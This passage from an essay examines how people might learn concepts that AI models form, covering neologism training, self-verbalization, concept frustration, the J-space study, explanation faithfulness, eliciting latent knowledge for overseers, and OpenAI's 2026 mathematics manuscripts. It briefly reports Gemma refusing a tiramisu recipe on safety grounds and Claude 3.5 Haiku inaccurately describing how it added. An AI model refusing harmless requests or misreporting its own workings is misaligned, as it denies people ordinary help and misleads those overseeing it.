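Sometimes the two contents are neither similar nor part of one another, and we have to devise a way to map one onto the other. One of Cappelen and Dever's examples comes from David Lewis, who held that the content of "I am hungry" is a property, being hungry, which the speaker ascribes to herself. Most philosophers think contents are propositions, which are true or false of the world as a whole. When Ann says "I am hungry", they can map what Lewis thinks she said onto the proposition that Ann is hungry. This usually works, but it leaves out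 that Ann is ascribing hunger to herself. If she had amnesia, she could read in a hospital file that Ann was hungry without realising that the file was about her.

Cappelen and Dever call the result "communication*", where the asterisk marks that it resembles communication closely enough to be useful. To choose a good bridge, they look at what contents are used for, such as explaining someone's actions or changing someone's beliefs. These uses come from human life, so we would first need versions that fit AI systems.

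Replacing a machine concept with the closest human one often loses the part we wanted to learn. Suppose a system flags 100 patients out of 1,000 as having the unknown factor behind the falling lifespans. The closest human category is diabetes, which covers 90 of those patients and 30 others. A doctor who takes the system to mean "diabetic" will agree with it on 96% of patients. But doctors already knew about diabetes. Anything new the system has found is in the 40 patients on whom they disagree, and equating its concept with diabetes means treating those disagreements as errors.

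### Integration

The second way, *integration*, is to acquire the machine's concept so that it becomes part of our own language. This can look very easy, because we can introduce the word "gloobish" and define it as "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes".

Cappelen and Dever think this makes understanding too easy. They compare it with "iliadic", which they define as meaning whatever the Greek opening of the *Iliad* means. Someone who knows no Greek can use the word correctly without knowing that the poem begins with anger. She would understand just as much if she quoted the Greek. In Richardson's terms, her understanding is indirect.

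A person who has only this definition can't tell which patients are gloobish when the system is switched off, or what else is likely to be true of them. She also can't disagree with the system. If a loose wire makes the light flash for left-handed patients, then left-handed patients are gloobish by definition. Somebody who had really learned the concept could say that the system had made a mistake.

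Cappelen and Dever would prefer a different kind of deference, in which the system fixes what the word means but isn't part of the meaning. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but by "elm" they still mean elms, because they leave it to botanists to say which trees those are. If "gloobish" worked like this, it would mean the property the system detects, whatever that is.

They are not sure that we can defer to a machine in this way. Deferring to someone may involve regarding them as more knowledgeable, and an AI system may not know anything in the ordinary sense. What integration requires also depends on how the system's states get their content. If the content comes from causal contact among users, interacting with the system for long enough might be enough. If it comes from conventions of trust and truthfulness, we may never achieve integration, because the system may be unable to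 take part in a convention.

Even if the deference works, it gives people little understanding of the concept. A person who can't tell an elm from a beech can use the word "elm" with its correct meaning while knowing almost nothing about elms. To acquire a machine concept more fully, people would have to sort new cases without the machine's help and draw conclusions from the result, which they would learn to do more through training than from a definition.

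### Teaching by examples

The most direct way to teach people a machine concept is to show them examples. In the doctoral thesis *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, which grew partly out of the AlphaZero study, Schut (2025) aims to extract machine-unique knowledge, meaning useful knowledge that a model has and no human yet does. Schut divides the work into four stages. Researchers decide what the explanation has to achieve, locate the concept in the model, check that it influences what the model does, and translate it into a form people can use. In the AlphaZero study, researchers carried out the last stage by showing people chess positions and AlphaZero's preferred moves, with no description in words.

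The choice of learners matters a good deal. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky described a zone between what a learner can do alone and what she can do with help. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, use this idea to explain why it made sense to teach AlphaZero's concepts to world champions, who were the most likely to know enough already to learn them with help. They describe those concepts as alien but learnable, so they use "alien" for something people don't yet have, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi use it for something people could never understand.

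People who learn a machine concept from examples may learn a different rule from the machine's. A similar problem happens when researchers use examples to find a concept inside a network. Schut made artificial pictures of coloured shapes and varied how often red shapes were triangles. When more of the red shapes were triangles, the direction she found for "red" also pointed partly towards triangles, and red then appeared to matter more to the network's recognition of striped triangles.

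Testing people on new cases can help check whether they have learned the machine's rule, but ordinary cases may not be enough to expose a wrong one. Suppose a pupil's rule and the machine's rule agree on 95% of the cases that normally come up. The chance that they agree on all of 20 random test cases is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 test cases it falls to 0.6%. Looking for cases where the two rules should give different answers is much more efficient, as Mahner and colleagues did when they found cages and wire mesh in a dimension that had seemed to be about animals. But this requires the teacher to have some idea of what the wrong rule might be.

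### A new word

We also can't easily talk about what we have learned from examples. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts.

A single word for a concept can be more useful than a long description in ordinary words. Hewitt and colleagues agree that such a description may exist for any concept, but ask us to imagine describing a house every time we wanted to mention one. Without the word "house", we would also have no easy way to form words like "houseboat". A good word has a useful level of detail too, covering enough cases to be worth having but excluding enough to be informative.

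Hewitt and colleagues also hope that new words will make researchers more careful. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather write "sentiment" with a small *M* for "machine", as a reminder that the neuron's concept probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out.

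To teach a language model a new word, Hewitt and colleagues give the word an embedding (a list of numbers) of its own and put it into ordinary requests. Each request comes with two responses, one that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't. Training then adjusts the numbers for the new word, *E*, to make the average loss as small as possible:

min over *E* of the average of *L*(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻),

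where *x* is the request, *y*⁺ is the response that fits and *y*⁻ is the one that doesn't. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

Suppose, to simplify, that the embedding is a single number *w*, and that the model prefers the fitting response with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*w*)).

At *w* = 0 the model has no preference and *p* is 50%. If the loss is −log *p*, one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 raises *w* to 0.5 and *p* to 73%, and a second step raises *p* to about 82%. Training has only found an input that brings out something the model could already do.

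Two of the experiments used new words to convey human concepts to Gemma, a language model from Google. In one, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma to write between 600 and 1,000 words, and none of its responses met that requirement. When they replaced "ensure" in the request with a new word, many more of its responses were long enough. In the other experiment, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having hit a randomly chosen target. A new word for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

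The third experiment went in the other direction. Gemma answered each request several times and scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scored ones. They then used the new word in place of "good" in requests for "extremely good" and "extremely *not* good" answers. Gemma scored the first group 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second 3.2, although none of the training requests had asked for the opposite of the new word. The first group was effusive, while the second included refusals, such as one that cited safety as the reason for not giving a tiramisu recipe.

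People could learn this about Gemma's standards by playing with the word. But the difference in scores is modest, and "effusive" is already an English word. The experiment is stronger evidence that a new word can combine with old ones in a sentence than that the word stood for something people lacked.

### Asking the model what the word means

A word for a machine concept doesn't help us until we know what it means. In later work, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) ask the model what a new word means and call its answer a self-verbalization. To check the answer, they replace the new word in the request with the model's description and see whether the model behaves the same way.

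The blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes a surprising early result. The researchers had trained a word on very short, single-sentence answers and asked a small version of Gemma for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack", which looked like a failure. But when they asked for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", the model listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and added the instruction to repeat. This was closer to the style of the training examples than what it wrote when they asked for a single sentence. "Lack" also worked to some extent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. The post calls such a word a machine-only synonym.

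"Lack" passed the test, though no English speaker would have guessed from it what the answers were like. The test shows that a description has the right effect on a model, but not whether people can learn anything from it. To find that out, we would have to give people the description and ask them to predict the model's answers.

Longer descriptions are easier to read, but they may be wrong. For a word trained on incorrect answers, Gemma generated a description of answers that showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt" and often had missing words or random characters, "like a digital shrug". The description is right that these are bad answers. But incorrect answers can also be fluent and complete, and a person who relied on this description would look for gibberish.

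No single question worked for every word, so the researchers ask many questions and have Gemini summarise the replies, which gives them a fuller picture. For the word trained on incorrect answers, the summary stated that the answers were incorrect. The researchers say they don't yet know when models can describe what they have learned in this way. They could tell good descriptions from bad ones because they already knew what the words for short and incorrect answers should mean. With a concept that no human has, a false description could sound as convincing as a true one.

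### Noticing that a concept is missing

Before we can name a concept or ask about it, we have to suspect that it exists. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect that a set of human concepts is incomplete.

They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distances from the North Pole and the South Pole. She expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. On the equator, each is about 10,000 kilometres. If she goes a tenth of the way down to the Earth's centre and measures along a sphere at that depth, both distances shrink to about 9,000 kilometres. She doesn't expect this because she has no concept of depth.

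In a network, the method compares directions in activation space. Two of them, 1 and 2, are for known human concepts. The third comes from a program that splits the activations into recurring patterns without using human labels. Write *Z* for the similarity between the two known directions, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ for their similarities to the third, where a negative number means that two directions are opposed. The three are *frustrated* if

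sign(*Z*) ≠ sign(*S*₁ × *S*₂).

For example, suppose a network judges whether headlines are sarcastic. The directions for positive and negative feeling are opposed, with *Z* = −0.5, but a third direction resembles both of them, with similarities of 0.6 and 0.7. The product of these similarities is 0.42. Its positive sign conflicts with the negative sign of *Z*, so the pair gets a frustration score of 0.42. The third direction might represent how strong the feeling is, whether positive or negative.

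Parisini and colleagues use a measure of similarity that gives more weight to directions that affect the network's answer when it is undecided. In 50 simulations of a round Earth and a flat one, this measure gave the round Earth a higher score (*p* = 0.005), while ordinary similarity didn't distinguish the two (*p* = 0.12). In 600 artificial datasets, frustration also reduced the accuracy of models that had to reason through the known concepts, but not that of unrestricted models, so the task itself had not become harder.

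They then tried two real tasks. One used 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic, with concepts for positive feeling, negative feeling and intensity. In the other, a model had to tell gulls from terns, with concepts for white upperparts, gull-like shape and solid wing pattern. In both tasks, the score for the first two concepts was higher when the researchers left out the third.

The result for each task was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.0488), and it came from ten rounds of training that were not independent because they used largely the same data. More fundamentally, people already had the concept of intensity, and the researchers knew they had left it out. The method can apparently detect that a list of concepts is incomplete, but a high score would not show what the missing concept was. Nobody has yet used the method to find a concept that was new to everyone.

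### What a model can put into words

Asking a model about its own concepts can reveal only those it is able to report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tried to identify these concepts. They compared them to the small part of a person's brain activity that the person can describe and reason with. Most of what the brain does, such as adjusting posture, happens without the person's knowledge.

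MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains the method, which the researchers call the Jacobian lens. It measures how a pattern of activations affects what the model later writes, averaged over many contexts. Suppose slightly strengthening a pattern makes the word "spider" more likely to appear later, whether the text is a poem, a recipe or a legal contract. When that pattern is active, we could say the model is ready to write about spiders, even if it never does. If the pattern helped produce "spider" in only one sentence, the average effect would be small.

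The patterns this method identifies form what the researchers call the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary by two neuroscientists, places it in a band of intermediate layers. They wrote the commentary while the study was under way, and the study changed partly in response to their questions, so the commentary is informed but not wholly independent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says the accessible part of human thought is special because we can describe it, control it and use it for deliberate reasoning. It claims that the J-space has a similar role in models, and that most of their processing takes place outside it.

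If this is right, a model could be honest and still be unable to describe many of its concepts. Claude 3.5 Haiku may have been in this position when it said it had carried the 1, though it had combined an estimate of the sum with the last digit. Researchers would have to study such concepts from the outside, as psychologists study the visual system. This makes the concepts harder to find but not necessarily harder to learn, since the rule about numbers ending in 6 and 9 can be explained in one line whether or not the model could have explained it.

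A model can also report only in words it knows. Schut studied what happens inside a large language model while it continues a French sentence about a boat. When she read its intermediate activations as words, the nouns for "water", "lake" and "sun" came out in English, and models trained on fewer languages did this more. Nothing is lost in this case, because "eau" and "water" mean the same thing. But a method that turns activations into words will also give the nearest available word for a machine concept, and that word may not match what the concept means.

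### Getting the answers right for the wrong reasons

A person who adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 will correctly predict Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer, but the model uses a different method. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would say that carrying the 1, as an explanation of how the model adds, has behavioural faithfulness because it gives the same outputs, but lacks explanatory faithfulness, which requires each step to match what happens in the corresponding layer of the network.

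An explanation that matches only a model's outputs can mislead people. On long sums, for example, models tend to make mistakes in columns that add up to 9 or 10, and someone who thinks they carry digits as people do would have no reason to expect this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that there are far too many possible inputs to check an explanation on all of them, so such an explanation may well fail in unfamiliar cases.

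Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give a reason to trust explanations that pass a harder test. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, even when researchers intervene on them, it would be something of a miracle if it were false. Philosophers have long defended the truth of successful scientific theories in this way. Their example is the account of modular addition by Nanda and colleagues. That account is the clock, and other researchers have since argued that networks don't really use it. The argument for trusting such explanations is still reasonable, but even a very successful explanation of a very small network can turn out to be wrong in an important step.

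We can also have excellent grounds for believing a machine without understanding why it is right. In cryptography, a *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to an AI system that recommends a stock and has always been right before. The investor's reason to buy comes from the system's record rather than from facts about the company. That may be enough for her, unless she suspects that the system has aims of its own.

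### Asking a model what it knows

People who oversee AI systems don't always need to understand them in depth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose. A rough explanation may be enough to monitor or steer a model, but guaranteeing that the model is safe would take a much more precise one.

Often an overseer just wants a true answer to a question. Suppose a model has learned to use photographs, sensor readings and inspectors' reports to predict which bridges will collapse. We want to know whether the model represents a certain bridge as safe, so we train a probe on bridges that inspectors have labelled "safe" or "unsafe". The probe does very well, but the category it has found inside the model could be either bridges that are safe or bridges that an inspector would call safe. Because all the labels came from inspectors, the second category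 fits them at least as well as the first.

A probe meant to identify safe bridges may instead identify bridges that inspectors would judge safe. These categories differ when a bridge has a crack that inspectors can't see. Even if the model has detected the crack from sensor readings, a probe that has found the second category will still label the bridge "safe". Researchers in AI safety call the general problem *eliciting latent knowledge*.

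This is harder than teaching people by examples, where a teacher can look for cases on which two rules disagree. Here, people can't label those cases. Engineers could label some bridges by taking them apart after demolition and looking for hidden cracks. A probe trained on those results would be more likely to find the right category. There may be no such check for the questions that matter most, such as whether a plan that no expert can follow will have bad effects in thirty years.

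The model may also have no category that matches ours. It might sort bridges into five groups, none of which corresponds to "safe". If we called two of the groups safe and the other three unsafe, we would be right about nearly every bridge, but as with the patients and diabetes, the errors would fall where the model's view differs from ours. Those are the cases where an overseer most needs to know the model's view. It would be better to find out what the five groups are and learn to use them. Until someone does, it seems wise to follow Hewitt and colleagues and give the model's version of "safe" its own name.

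Even a good understanding of one model is incomplete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that people mostly deal with larger systems, in which a model uses tools or works alongside other models. A feature inside the model might only point to something stored elsewhere in the system.

### The proofs of October 2026

Mathematics is an unusual test because people can sometimes be certain that a machine is right before they understand why. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems.

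Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* puts the number of formalized results at about 300. OpenAI says that some of the results that have not been formalized could contain errors, and it has already withdrawn or corrected several papers. A checked proof establishes that the formal statement is true, but it may not contain any idea that a reader can learn from, just as a full record of a network's arithmetic establishes what the output is but explains very little.

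The praise so far has mostly been for the results. One result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The new paper claims that none has a real part above 7/8, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," wrote Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*.

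The complaints are largely about understanding. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". Tom's Hardware mentions explanations that made no sense, and the criticism that mathematicians can't build on results without knowing how the model reached them. By this account, the work has not opened any new field of mathematical understanding.

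Some mathematicians object on principle. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that, before this release, more than two dozen Fields Medal winners had warned in an open letter that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, afterwards shared a statement from a group that wants mathematics to centre on human understanding.

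None of this shows that the proofs contain concepts people can't learn. A badly written paper may contain an ordinary argument, and people write such papers too. These early reactions also don't identify a new concept that the model invented. It is too soon to tell, since experts may need years to work through the material, and OpenAI has given them limited help by publishing summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families. People also had to edit the paper on the zeta function to make it readable, which suggests that writing a proof others can follow is still partly a separate task from finding it.

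OpenAI says it will pay for workshops on understanding the most important results. The organisers could borrow a test from the chess study and give a problem that the model never attempted to two groups of mathematicians, one that has studied one of the proofs and one that has only read the theorem. If only the first group can use the proof's main idea to solve the problem, its members have learned more than that the theorem is true.
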